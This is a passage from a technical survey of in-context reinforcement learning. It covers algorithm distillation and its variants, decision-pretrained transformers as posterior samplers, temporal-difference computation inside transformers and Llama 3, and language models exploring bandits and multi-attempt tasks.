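Collecting thousands of learning histories takes a lot of computation, and many learning algorithms are unstable or sensitive to their settings. *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) uses synthetic histories instead. It starts with a competent player and replaces each action with a random one with probability ε. Play is completely random at first because ε starts at 1, then ε falls slightly after every action and stays at 0 for the last tenth of the record. The record looks like a learner's, although the player's policy never changes.

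In the grid worlds, the player was a program that knew where the goal was. A transformer trained on its noisy records learned to find goals it had not seen in training. In another experiment, the researchers left some noise in until the end, so even the best play in the records was mediocre. The transformer did much better, averaging 14.08 against 6.36 in Dark Room, 1.74 against 1.0 in Key-to-Door and 0.92 against 0.52 in Watermaze. One possible reason is that the network continues the trend towards less noise beyond the end of the records.

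When the player reached only 30% of the best possible score in Key-to-Door, the transformer still did better than the player but had trouble finding the door. At 15%, it failed to learn effectively, probably because the records contained too few examples of reaching the door. Reducing the noise over 2,000 episodes worked best. When the reduction took only 200 episodes, the records contained too little exploration, and when it took 10,000, the improvement was so gradual that the transformer had difficulty learning it.

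Noise may also be a poor substitute for real learning on harder tasks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, compared noise-made records with real learning histories on six types of task in Minigrid, a set of grid worlds with walls, doors and lava. On four of them, transformers trained on noise-made records had average scores of 0.04 to 0.22 per episode, compared with 0.87 to 0.94 for those trained on real histories. On the two types with lava, the scores were nearly equal. A different pace might have narrowed the gap, but it is too large to dismiss. The noise method is still used where real histories are impractical to collect, and *Vintix* (2025) extends it to continuous actions, such as those of a robot's joints.

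The training data need not even appear to show gradual progress. *In-Context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Tomasi and Ghiassian, 2024) joins together episodes of the same task that need not come from a learner. Each episode is labelled 1 if it scored higher than every earlier episode and 0 otherwise, and the network learns to predict actions given the label. In use, the software always sets the label to 1, so the network produces actions typical of episodes that beat all earlier ones. Training also gives extra weight to actions that the original players seldom took, so that the network doesn't simply copy their habits. In grid worlds, the network solved new tasks in tens of episodes, while algorithm distillation needed hundreds.

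### A fixed list of actions

The transformer in algorithm distillation ends in a layer with one output for each action. A newly added action therefore has no output, and reordering the actions makes the outputs stand for the wrong ones. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2023) found that success in Dark Room fell when they shuffled or replaced the actions, and that adding shuffled actions to the training data did not help.

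To solve this problem, Headless-AD removes the network's final layer. At every training step, it assigns each action a new random vector and lists these vectors at the start of the context. The network outputs a vector, and the software chooses an action with a similar vector. Because the action vectors are random, the network can learn what an action does only from the history.

Sinii and colleagues trained Headless-AD on bandits with 4 to 20 arms, and it performed about as well as Thompson sampling on bandits with up to 50 arms. In a version of Dark Room, each action was a sequence of three moves, which gave 125 actions. Headless-AD trained on 50 of them and kept a similar success rate on the other 75 and on the full set. It did better on these larger sets than ordinary algorithm distillation retrained for each one.

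### Inherited slowness and sudden drops

Training on shortened histories makes the copy learn faster, but it still imitates the source algorithm's mistakes. Many learning algorithms deliberately change their policy only a little at a time, so they keep taking bad actions for a while after finding better ones. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2025) tries to correct this by training the network to predict the next observation, the reward and the total reward still to come, as well as the source algorithm's next action. When choosing an action, the network proposes several, predicts where each would lead, and takes the one with the best predicted outcome. The predictions don't inherit the source algorithm's slowness, because an action's effects don't depend on how fast the algorithm learns.

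Planning helped ordinary algorithm distillation on only some tasks for a simulated robot arm. Success rose from 73% to 83% at inserting a peg and from 67% to 71% at sweeping, but hardly changed at reaching, pushing, or picking up and placing an object. Planning helped more consistently when used with a different transformer, which makes high-level decisions that each guide several actions. Its success at inserting a peg rose from 76% to 87%, and it reached 100% on the other four tasks.

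The choice of source algorithm mattered much more. When the histories came from another algorithm, which the researchers had not tuned for these tasks, the same transformer scored only 1% on peg insertion without planning and 3% with it. Planning can help the transformer make better use of what it learns from the histories, but it can't compensate when there is very little in them to learn.

Zhang and colleagues noticed a different weakness. In Dark Room, algorithm distillation was slow to recover from an occasional bad episode, which often led to several more. They suspect that the network relies on the rewards of individual episodes, which are a noisy measure of how good its policy is when it has made only a few attempts. To put a steadier measure in the context, they label each step of the training histories with the average return of the policy that produced it, and train the transformer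 to predict this value along with the next action. At test time, the transformer's predicted value is added to the context at each step, where it can influence later actions.

The table compares the two methods on Minigrid. A drop is an episode whose return was at least 5% below the previous episode's.

| Task type | Average return, without values | Average return, with values | Episodes with a drop, without values | Episodes with a drop, with values |
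|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple crossing, smaller | 0.929 | 0.945 | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Simple crossing, larger | 0.865 | 0.902 | 15.8% | 13.2% |
| Blocked door and pickup | 0.911 | 0.955 | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Unlocking a door | 0.940 | 0.966 | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| Lava crossing, three obstacles | 0.918 | 0.921 | 3.7% | 5.2% |
| Lava crossing, two obstacles | 0.937 | 0.943 | 2.1% | 1.6% |

The improvements in return are small, partly because scores were already close to the maximum, and drops became more common on one of the lava tasks. However, the values seem to affect what the network does, since replacing them with zeros or freezing them lowered returns on both task types tested. Training the network to predict the values without putting them back in the context also worked less well than the full method.

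### The method in 2026

Algorithm distillation is now a standard baseline. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), for example, includes it along with a version that also reads a teammate's last action. The method's most persistent practical problem is that the context has to hold several episodes, and many interesting tasks have long ones. Laskin and colleagues gave this as its main limitation. A transformer compares each step in the context with the others, so the computation needed to process a history grows with the square of its length.

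Ma and colleagues address this by compressing the older part of the history. One transformer turns it into a small, fixed number of vectors, and another chooses actions from these vectors and the most recent steps. They tested this on a bandit task with 50 pulls, then a run of meaningless steps, then 50 more pulls. In training, the interruption lasted 50 steps. Ordinary algorithm distillation with a short context lost the results of its earlier pulls and had to explore again. With a long context, it coped with an interruption of 50 steps but did much worse with 100 or 200. The compressed version matched UCB at both longer lengths.

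Compression also reduced the computation per action, to 19% of the usual amount in Dark Room and 7% on the robot tasks. But training is less stable, because errors pass back through many rounds of compression. A longer memory also doesn't make up for a weak source algorithm. In Key-to-Door, where the source algorithm performed poorly, the compressed version did better than ordinary algorithm distillation but worse than decision-pretrained transformers, which learn from the best action in each situation.

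Run and Ding call the distribution of histories the critical design variable. They suggest that a model might learn to cope with a changing task if its training histories include such changes. Experiments on safety show how much the choice of histories can matter. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has to earn rewards while keeping a separate cumulative cost, for example from touching hazards, within a budget. In earlier attempts to distil an ordinary safe learning algorithm, the return stayed below zero in every episode on two simulated running tasks with a hidden speed limit, and a simulated car rarely reached its goal.

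The researchers replaced the learning algorithm with a teacher they designed. It searches for the hidden goal or speed limit, exploring more when more of the budget remains. After its first reward or cost, it switches to an expert policy that makes the best use of what it has found. The teacher doesn't know the task in advance, so its histories show how to search as well as how to act afterwards. Trained on these histories, the distilled agent earned average returns of about 207 and 351 on the running tasks, and the car reached its goal in 49% of the final episodes. On a second navigation task, every method they tried had a success rate below 35%.

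Varying the budget from one training history to the next also helped, nearly doubling success on the two navigation tasks, although it did not always lower the cost. When every history started with the largest budget, the agent had few examples of how to behave with a small one.

The same researchers added a safeguard that works outside the network's context. A second output of the network predicts the immediate cost of each action, and the software multiplies the action's probability by exp(−λ × predicted cost) before rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. The number λ starts at 0 and changes after each episode:

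λ_new = λ + η × (cost of the episode − budget) / largest budget,

where η sets the size of the step and the software keeps λ between 0 and a fixed maximum. Overspending makes the agent more cautious in the next episode, and underspending makes it less so. The weights stay frozen, but part of what the agent learns from experience is now in λ instead of the context.

This version had a lower average cost than the unmodified distilled agent on all five tasks, but a lower final return on four. On one running task, it exceeded the budget in 18% of episodes instead of 36%, but its return was 18% lower. It doesn't guarantee staying within the budget, partly because it predicts only the immediate cost of an action and not the costs that may follow. Another practical drawback is that someone has to design the teacher's search method, its expert policy and the signal for switching between them separately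 for each environment.

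## What the network computes when it adapts

A rising score shows that a frozen network is using its record, but several computations could produce it. Researchers have proposed three main candidates. The network may work out which tasks fit the record and act as if one of them were the real task, which is posterior sampling. It may estimate how much reward each state leads to and correct those estimates after each error, as temporal-difference learning does. Or it may recognise the task from training and repeat the behaviour that worked there.

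The candidate explanations are compatible because they describe different things. Posterior sampling specifies how probable each action should be after a given record, but not the internal procedure that produces those probabilities. Temporal-difference learning is a procedure, so researchers have to look for it in the network's weights or internal activity. Recognition concerns the range of tasks a network can handle.

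| Candidate | What would count against it | Where researchers have looked |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampling | Action probabilities that shift when only irrelevant details of the record change | Small transformers trained on bandits |
| Temporal-difference learning | No trace of prediction errors inside the network, or no effect from removing them | Small transformers trained to estimate values; one large language model |
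| Recognition | Success on tasks with no familiar counterpart | Language models that label text; networks trained on random worlds |

### Learning to name the best action

The case for posterior sampling rests on the decision-pretrained transformer, which Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. Algorithm distillation trains a network to predict what a learner did next. This method trains it to predict what the learner should have done. For each training example, the software draws a task, collects a set of trials from it, picks a state s and looks up the best action a* in that state. The trials can come from random play, an expert or a learning algorithm. Training then lowers the loss

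L(θ) = − Σⱼ log M_θ(a* | s, Dⱼ),

averaged over many such examples. Dⱼ is the first j trials, and M_θ(a* | s, Dⱼ) is the probability that the network gives to the best action after reading them. Because the sum runs over every j, the network practises answering from short records as well as long ones.

The trained network explores even though its loss has no exploration term. After training, it samples its actions from its predictions, as in algorithm distillation. If each of five arms is equally likely to be the best, the network's best initial prediction gives each a probability of one fifth, so the agent tries them all. As results come in, the predictions concentrate on fewer arms and the agent explores less.

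On new five-armed bandits, Lee and colleagues' network matched UCB and Thompson sampling over 500 pulls, and it also handled noise levels that were not in its training data. In another test, the arms' payoffs were related in the same way across tasks, so a result on one arm gave information about the others. The training data came from Thompson sampling, which did not use these relations, but the network learned to use them. It did much better than Thompson sampling and nearly as well as an algorithm that had the relations built in.

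The method also worked in Dark Room, on a 10-by-10 grid with goals held out from training. Given records of random play that had earned 1.1 points on average, the network earned 61.5. Algorithm distillation did worse with such records because it learns to play somewhat better than its record, rather than as well as possible. In a variant with three possible tasks, the network pieced together a route for one from expert routes for the other two. The training labels did not have to be perfect, since results were about as good when agents trained by an ordinary algorithm supplied the "best" actions.

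### A posterior worked out by hand

Suppose a bandit has two arms, each with an unknown win probability that is equally likely beforehand to be anything between 0 and 1. Arm A has won three times and lost once, and arm B has won once and lost once. Posterior sampling is the same as Thompson sampling on a bandit, so the agent draws a win rate for each arm from its posterior and plays the arm with the higher draw.

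After w wins and l losses, the plausibility of a win rate p is proportional to pʷ(1 − p)ˡ. For A, this gives the density 20p³(1 − p). For B, the probability that its rate lies below p comes to 3p² − 2p³. The sampler therefore chooses A with probability

∫₀¹ 20p³(1 − p)(3p² − 2p³) dp = 5/7,

or about 71%. If A then loses once more, its density becomes 60p³(1 − p)² and the probability of choosing it falls to 25/42, or about 60%. An agent that simply played the arm with the better average would choose A every time in both cases.

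A perfectly trained network would give the same numbers. Among all the training bandits that produced this record, A is the better arm in five out of seven. The loss is lowest when the network's probability for A equals that share, so sampling from its predictions is equivalent to sampling from the posterior.

Lee and colleagues prove that, on any task and after any record, an ideal decision-pretrained transformer behaves exactly like a posterior sampler whose prior matches the mix of training tasks. "Ideal" here means that the network reproduces the training distribution exactly, which would take unlimited data and a flexible enough network, and that training covers every record the network might read.

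Another assumption is that each choice in the training records depends only on what the record already shows. If an expert who knew which arm was better had played the bandit above, the four pulls of A against two of B would be evidence that A was better, and the sum above would leave that evidence out. Lee and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a second network on records that favoured the best arm. That network did not resemble Thompson sampling and behaved more like a cautious rule that avoids arms with few trials.

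In tasks with several steps, a posterior sampler draws one hypothesis at the start of each episode and keeps it throughout, so it walks all the way to one possible goal. A network that samples each action separately could start towards one corner and then turn towards another. The theorem therefore covers a modified network that also takes the states and actions of the current episode as input. The networks in the maze experiments lacked this input, so they only approximate posterior sampling.

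With these assumptions, the total regret over K episodes grows no faster than

C · H^(3/2) · S · √(AK),

up to logarithmic factors, for a task with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. Because the regret grows with the square root of K, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. C is the largest factor by which any task is more common in use than it was in training. For a task that never came up in training, C is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

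### Trained networks against the theorem

Real networks have limited data and size. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether they come close enough to the ideal to be described as posterior samplers. They count a network as a posterior sampler if its action probabilities could come from some prior beliefs combined with some fixed way of acting on a belief. Even this broad definition implies two conditions.

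One is that the probability of choosing each arm should depend only on the number of pulls and total reward of each arm. The sampler would choose A with probability 5/7 whether A's four pulls went win, win, win, loss or loss, win, win, win.

The other condition is that beliefs must not drift in a predictable direction. Suppose the agent is about to pull A again. On the evidence so far, it should expect a win with probability 2/3. A win would raise its probability of choosing A to 65/84, about 77%, and a loss would lower it to 25/42. The average of the two outcomes is

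2/3 × 65/84 + 1/3 × 25/42 = 5/7,

which is exactly where it stands now. An agent that could foresee its own confidence rising ought to be more confident already. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

To test the first condition, Chen and colleagues altered the records of 5,000 fresh bandits per test without changing any arm's totals. They either sorted the trials from lowest to highest reward or replaced each reward with the arm's average plus random noise that summed to zero. They tested bandits with continuous rewards, win-or-lose bandits (sorting only) and bandits with related arms, using records of 25 to 500 trials. The decision-pretrained transformer failed all 56 tests, and the largest p-value was about 0.0002.

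These figures show that the shifts are systematic, but the shifts may be small, since 5,000 bandits are enough to detect a very small one. The sorted records are also unlike anything in the training data. A true posterior sampler would pass anyway, but the network's failure may partly reflect how it handles unfamiliar input and may exaggerate its errors on ordinary records. Chen and colleagues ruled out sensitivity to trial order as the only cause by rebuilding the network so that it could not see the order. Sorting then made no difference, but the network still failed every test with replaced rewards, so it must have been responding to the spread of the individual rewards, which carries no information here.

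Testing for drift requires a network that can simulate the rest of the game. The standard version predicts no rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that do. One predicts the best action and its reward, and the other predicts the next action and reward in records of Thompson sampling. They had each variant continue a record 5,000 times using its own predictions, then compared its average action probabilities before and after. The first variant drifted in every test and the second in all but two. Both failed every test with altered records.

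The result for the first variant is open to objection because that variant learned to predict the best arm's rewards. The continuations it generates may contain higher rewards than an arm would give on average, so even a perfect posterior sampler could drift. The second variant doesn't have this problem and is more informative. On bandits with continuous rewards, its regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling, although its action probabilities differed. A regret curve like Thompson sampling's is therefore poor evidence of posterior sampling, which matters to anyone who hopes to specify in advance how such a network will act.

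These results don't contradict the theorem, because the networks don't meet its assumptions. They had four layers and trained on 80,000 bandits, or 800,000 for the bandits with related arms. Larger networks with more data might come closer. The idea for the drift test came from Falck, Wang and Holmes, who found similar violations in 2024 when language models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 learned from examples in their prompts.

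### Correcting a value one error at a time

Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton described in 1988, estimates the value V(s) of each state, meaning the discounted reward that an agent can expect from there on. After a move from state s to state s′ with reward r, it computes the prediction error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and changes V(s) to V(s) + αδ, where α sets the size of the step. The error is positive when the move turned out better than the old estimate suggested.

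Suppose an agent moves from a start to a hall and gets no reward, then leaves the hall through a door, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Let γ be 0.9, let α be 0.5, and let both values begin at 0. On the first pass, δ is 0 for the move into the hall, because the hall's value is still 0. For the move out of the hall, δ = 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so the hall's value rises to 5. On the second pass, δ for the move into the hall is 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the start's value rises too. Each pass extends the reward's effect back by one step.

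| Passes over the record | Value of the start | Value of the hall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 15 | 8.996 | 9.9997 |

The true values are 9 and 10. In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) found weights that make each layer of a transformer perform exactly one such pass, so a 15-layer transformer can produce the last line of the table in a single forward pass.

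The input to this transformer is a grid of numbers with one column per move. Each of these columns lists the features of the state, the discounted features of the next state and, at the bottom, the reward. A final column holds the state whose value the user wants to know. Every layer changes only the bottom row. Since all values start at 0, the rewards in that row are also the first prediction errors. Attention compares the states in different columns and passes each move's error to the columns that involve the same state. The bottom row then holds the errors that remain under the improved values. In the example, these errors go from 0 and 10 to 4.5 and 5. The value estimate builds up at the bottom of the final column, with its sign reversed.

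Proving that such weights exist doesn't show that training would find them. *Transformers as Decision Makers*, a theoretical paper from 2023, had already described weights that carry out reinforcement learning algorithms. Wang, Blaser and colleagues object that its construction is overly complicated and that there is no evidence that training can produce it. They do have such evidence for their own construction. They trained a three-layer transformer to estimate values on 4,000 random versions of a standard test problem called Boyan's chain, with all the weights free to change. Averaged over 30 runs, the learned weights closely matched the constructed ones. The same kind of transformer could have carried out a rival method, residual gradient, but training did not produce the weights for it.

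Temporal-difference learning emerged only when both the transitions and the features varied across tasks. For a single layer, Wang, Blaser and colleagues prove that training cannot leave a certain family of weights, which includes weights for temporal-difference learning, once it has entered that family. They don't prove that training reaches the family in the first place.

The result covers a narrow kind of system. The transformer estimates the value of a fixed policy and never chooses an action. It also uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax that turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1.

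### More layers, more steps or more experience

Two studies from 2026 work out how fast such a computation approaches the right answer. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, put the softmax back. In their version, each state's value changes by a weighted average of the errors of all recorded moves, with more weight on moves from similar states. They prove that after L layers the error is at most

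(1 − c)ᴸ × (initial error) + (a term proportional to 1/√n),

where n is the length of the record and c is a small positive number. The first part shrinks with every layer. The second doesn't, because no amount of computation can make up for a short record.

The proof requires each state to give more than (1 + γ)/2 of its attention to records of itself, which is 95% when the discount factor γ is 0.9. The margin above that threshold is c. At that discount factor, c must be less than 0.05, so the proof guarantees that the initial error will halve only with at least 14 layers. Actual networks may do better than the bound. In experiments with three layers, the learned weights again resembled the constructed ones, and the part that computes the prediction error began to form only after attention had become fairly concentrated.

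A transformer can make more passes without more layers by using chain of thought, in which it writes out intermediate results and reads them back before giving its answer. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) shows that a transformer with one linear layer can make one temporal-difference pass per written step. The error again falls by a constant factor with each step until it reaches a floor, which is roughly proportional to 1/n on the paper's squared measure of error. In the paper's experiments, training on 5,000 random chains, with 16 written steps for each, produced weights close to those in the proof.

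However, this model writes a list of numbers representing its current value estimates. The theorem shows that a model can do this computation through written steps, but it doesn't establish whether the sentences a language model writes do anything similar.

### Prediction errors in a language model

Ordinary pretraining teaches a language model only to predict text, and nobody designs its weights for reinforcement learning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for prediction errors inside Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. The model represents each piece of text as 8,192 numbers at each of 80 successive blocks. These numbers seldom have a clear meaning individually, so the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses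 the numbers as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once.

In the main task, the model chose left or right to reach one of two states, then chose left or right again for a reward. The first choice never earned a reward directly, so a good player had to value it for what it led to. The model played 100 runs of 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven episodes of each. It scored well above chance, while a version with 8 billion parameters did not.

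Demircan and colleagues then tested which simple learner best predicted the model's choices. Q-learning, which updates its estimates with temporal-difference errors, had a misfit score of 2,729, where lower is better. A learner based only on immediate reward scored 2,864, and a rule of repeating earlier choices scored 5,745. In block 34, they found a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.58 with the Q-learner's prediction error and jumped when the rewards or transitions changed without warning.

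A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and anyone who searches enough features will find one that matches. Interfering with the model gave stronger evidence. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model earned less and played less like a Q-learner. Switching off an unrelated feature in the same block did not make it play less like one. Forcing the original feature to a strongly negative value also weakened the traces of values and errors in later activity.

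In a second experiment, the model read the moves of Q-learning agents on a five-by-five grid and predicted what they would do next. Its predictions were better when the text included the true rewards than when it included random ones. Four of the model's features correlated with the agents' prediction errors at 0.75 or higher, and removing them made the model's predictions clearly worse. But the model may have tracked these errors to predict the agents' moves, which wouldn't show that it learns the same way itself.

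Prediction errors also appeared in a task without rewards. The model read 401 names from a random walk around a hidden network of 15 points and learned to predict which name could come next. Features inside it matched a temporal-difference method for learning which points tend to follow which. The model may therefore have a general way of correcting predictions about sequences and also apply it to rewards. The experiments cover only one model on small, well-defined problems, so it is unclear whether such features guide a language agent through a long task, where most of the record is text and explicit rewards are rare.

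### Recognising a familiar task

Recognition is the least demanding candidate, because the behaviour is already in the weights and the context only has to select it. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) separates task recognition from task learning in language models. A model can recognise a task just by seeing what kinds of inputs and labels occur. Given some film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", it can guess that it should classify sentiment, even without seeing which label goes with which review. To learn a task, a model has to work out the rule from how inputs are paired with labels.

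An experimenter can separate the two by replacing the labels with meaningless symbols and randomly reassigning them for every prompt. The symbols carry no information about the task, so only a model that uses the pairs can do well. Reversing or scrambling the rewards in an agent's record serves the same purpose.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both abilities as language models trained and found that the two compete. Models learned worse from examples when the competition was stronger. The researchers also combined two small models adaptively, and the pair outperformed a larger model with more than twice the parameters.

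Other evidence comes from models' internal activity. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) reports a search for moments when a label makes this activity point to a word for the task itself, such as "capital" after an example that pairs Germany with Berlin. Such words appeared for some sets of examples but not others, and "sentiment" did not come up clearly with film reviews. A missing word is weak evidence, though, since a model could recognise a task without representing its name.

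All this work concerns labelling text, which involves no actions or rewards. For agents, the best evidence is still the OmniRL experiment, in which only the networks trained on many worlds adapted well to new ones. According to Moeini and colleagues, it is an open problem why recent networks handle unfamiliar tasks so much better than early ones did.

The two-armed bandit shows how recognition relates to posterior sampling. Suppose a network has trained on only two machines. On the first, A wins 90% of the time and B 10%, and on the second these rates are swapped. The network is given the same record as before: three wins and a loss on A, and one of each on B. B's results cancel out, and A's make the first machine 81 times as likely as the second. An ideal network with this training would choose A about 99% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained on every possible pair of win rates.

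Both networks follow posterior sampling and differ only in which tasks their priors include. The first needs less evidence when its prior includes the machine. But on a new machine where A wins 60% of the time and B 70%, it may settle on A permanently, because each win on A counts as evidence for the first machine as strongly as each loss counts against it, and wins are more frequent. The network cannot represent the possibility that both arms are fairly good. The second network would keep trying B often enough to find out that it was better.

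### A maze solver that fits none of the descriptions

A network may also solve its tasks by a method that researchers had not considered. In *From Memories to Maps*, Ching Fang and Kanaka Rajan examined decision-pretrained transformers trained to find rewards in five-by-five grids and branching mazes. Each network read a record of exploration in its environment and then had to choose a move from a given position.

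Neither values nor planning a route at the moment of choice explained how the network chose its moves. If it used values, the researchers should have been able to decode them from its internal activity. In the branching mazes they could do so only within two or three steps of the reward, too close to guide the agent from farther away. In the grids they could decode values easily, but the values fitted the straight-line distance to the goal better than the number of moves. A planner has to consult the places between its position and the goal, yet hiding the memories of those places from the network's decision did not hurt its performance.

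In the grids, the network appears to build a map. Its first layers join neighbouring moves into a consistent layout. By the second layer, the researchers could read off the agent's position and the direction of the goal. The network then picks a move in that direction. This explains why, in over 60% of tests, it took shortcuts through squares it had never visited, compared with 2% for random choices.

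That wouldn't work in a branching maze, where the agent may have to go back towards the root to reach the reward. The test maze had 127 positions. At six of them, on the path from the root to the reward, the agent had to choose left or right. At all the others, the correct move was to go back towards the root or, at the reward, to stay. The network seems to mark the memories that lie on this path, working outwards from the reward. When the agent has to move, the network checks whether its current position appears in a marked memory. If so, the agent takes the turn stored there, and otherwise it goes back towards the root.

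In both cases, the network does much of its computation while reading the record and stores the results alongside the memories. Fang and Rajan made this possible by placing the record before the question. Lee and colleagues placed the question first, so their networks may divide the computation differently, even though the training goal was the same.

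## Language models given their past attempts and rewards

Most of the networks described so far learned to use rewards because they were trained to do little else. General language models, the kind behind chatbots, learned mainly by predicting text. Researchers disagree about whether these models also learn from rewards in a prompt.

In the usual test, a model attempts a task, and a person, a program or another model scores the attempt. Software then adds the attempt and its score to the prompt, asks for a new attempt, and repeats the process. One task in *Reward Is Enough* is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a model might add 9 and 10 to get 19, subtract 13 to get 6, and add 4 to get 10. The first two steps score 3 points each, because 4 and 6 can still make 24, and the last scores 0. With this record in its prompt,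 a model that uses the scores should repeat the first two steps and then multiply 4 by 6.

Rising scores in this loop don't prove that the model uses the scores it is given, because it may just copy useful parts of earlier attempts regardless of how they scored.

### Five buttons

Bandits are a good place to start because the model can learn only from its past choices and their rewards. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested three models from 2023, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, on a bandit with five buttons. The best button gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the others with probability 0.4. The researchers varied the prompt, for example by adding a hint about exploring, replacing the raw record with a summary, or telling the model to reason in writing before it chose.

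Most runs lasted 100 rounds, which is too short for total reward to separate good play from bad, so the researchers measured two kinds of failure directly. In a suffix failure, the model permanently stops pressing the best button. In a uniform-like failure, it keeps pressing all the buttons about equally often. The evenness score in the table is five times the least-used button's share of the presses, so it would be 1 if the model pressed all five buttons equally often. Reward is scaled so that always pressing a worse button averages 0 and always pressing the best one averages 1.

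| Player | Runs without the best button in the last 50 rounds | Evenness | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Greedy rule | 48% | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, answering with probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 with hint, summary and written reasoning | 0% | 0.33 | 0.47 |

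An agent that has stopped pressing a button gets no more evidence about it, so a suffix failure tends to be permanent. One can easily start under the greedy rule, which presses each button once and then always chooses the one with the best average. If the best button gives no reward on its first press, its average is 0, and any button that has given a reward even once will always have a higher average. The chance that the best button gives no reward in the first five presses and at least one other button does is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or about 35%, and other unlucky sequences make the total chance of a suffix failure higher.

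GPT-4 with the basic prompt failed about as often as the greedy rule, but it had the highest median reward in the table. In many runs it happened to settle on the best button early and kept choosing it. In a longer test of 500 rounds, more than 60% of the 20 runs had suffix failures, and the average reward was well below that of the standard algorithms.

In another version, GPT-4 gave a probability for each button and the software used those probabilities to pick one at random. This prevented suffix failures, but the model kept pressing bad buttons almost as often as good ones. Only one version avoided both failures. Its prompt hinted at the need to explore, listed the number of presses and the average reward for each button, and told the model to reason step by step. The researchers had tried ten versions with GPT-4, running each ten times, so one might have passed by luck. But in 40 further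 runs of 200 rounds each, this version had suffix failures only 3% of the time, compared with 12% when the prompt gave the raw record instead of the summary.

### Leaving the arithmetic to software

The summary probably helped because the model no longer had to count and average. Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLvE*, went further and gave models the quantities that UCB uses. For each option a, these are the average reward so far and an exploration bonus,

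α√(log t / N(a)),

where t is the number of rounds so far, N(a) is how often the agent has chosen a, and α sets how much it explores. Suppose that after 100 rounds, one option has averaged 0.6 over 95 tries and another has averaged 0.5 over 5. With α = 1, the bonuses are 0.22 and 0.96, so UCB compares 0.82 with 1.46 and picks the less familiar option. A model that receives these numbers only has to add them and choose the larger total. Good play then shows that it can follow an exploration algorithm, which is easier than working out when to explore.

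Nie and colleagues also trained language models on records of UCB's play, a form of algorithm distillation. Their tests included bandits with 5 or 20 options and a film recommendation task built from real ratings, where the best choice depends on the user. On the recommendation task, this training brought Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, close to UCB's performance. Smaller models with this training could also explore better than larger ones without it.

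Summaries are less useful in complicated tasks. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that when there are many options or many kinds of user, an agent tries each combination only a few times, so a table of averages is hardly shorter than the raw record.

Unlike UCB, language models also bring associations with words to a task. Nie and colleagues gave some options meaningless names, such as "Video AA", and others descriptive names, such as "Supreme Sylvan Sandals". According to *Semantic Bandits* (2026), the expectations that come with the meanings of words (semantic priors) bias the balance between exploration and exploitation.

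### Training over several attempts

A language model can also learn to explore through reinforcement over several attempts, like the networks of 2016. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a method they call LaMer. The model gets up to three attempts at the same task. After a failure, it writes a short reflection, and the next attempt starts with the earlier attempts and reflections in context. Training gives the opening of the first attempt credit for

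g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂,

where g₀, g₁ and g₂ are the returns of the three attempts and γ is a discount factor, normally 0.6. If success is worth 1 point, a failed first attempt still earns 0.6 when the second one succeeds. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give it nothing.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one and three attempts, compared with the best ordinary reinforcement learning method. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes, and Webshop simulates an online shop.

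| Task | Ordinary training, one attempt | Ordinary training, three attempts | LaMer, one attempt | LaMer, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

LaMer started lower on Minesweeper and Webshop and finished much higher on all three tasks, but the rise alone doesn't show that it learned from its failures. If all Minesweeper boards were equally hard, a model that had no memory of earlier attempts and solved 44.1% each time would solve 83% within three attempts. Boards vary in difficulty, so such a model would actually solve fewer than 83%. But Jiang and colleagues also found that ordinary training makes a model's attempts more alike, so it has less to gain from trying again.

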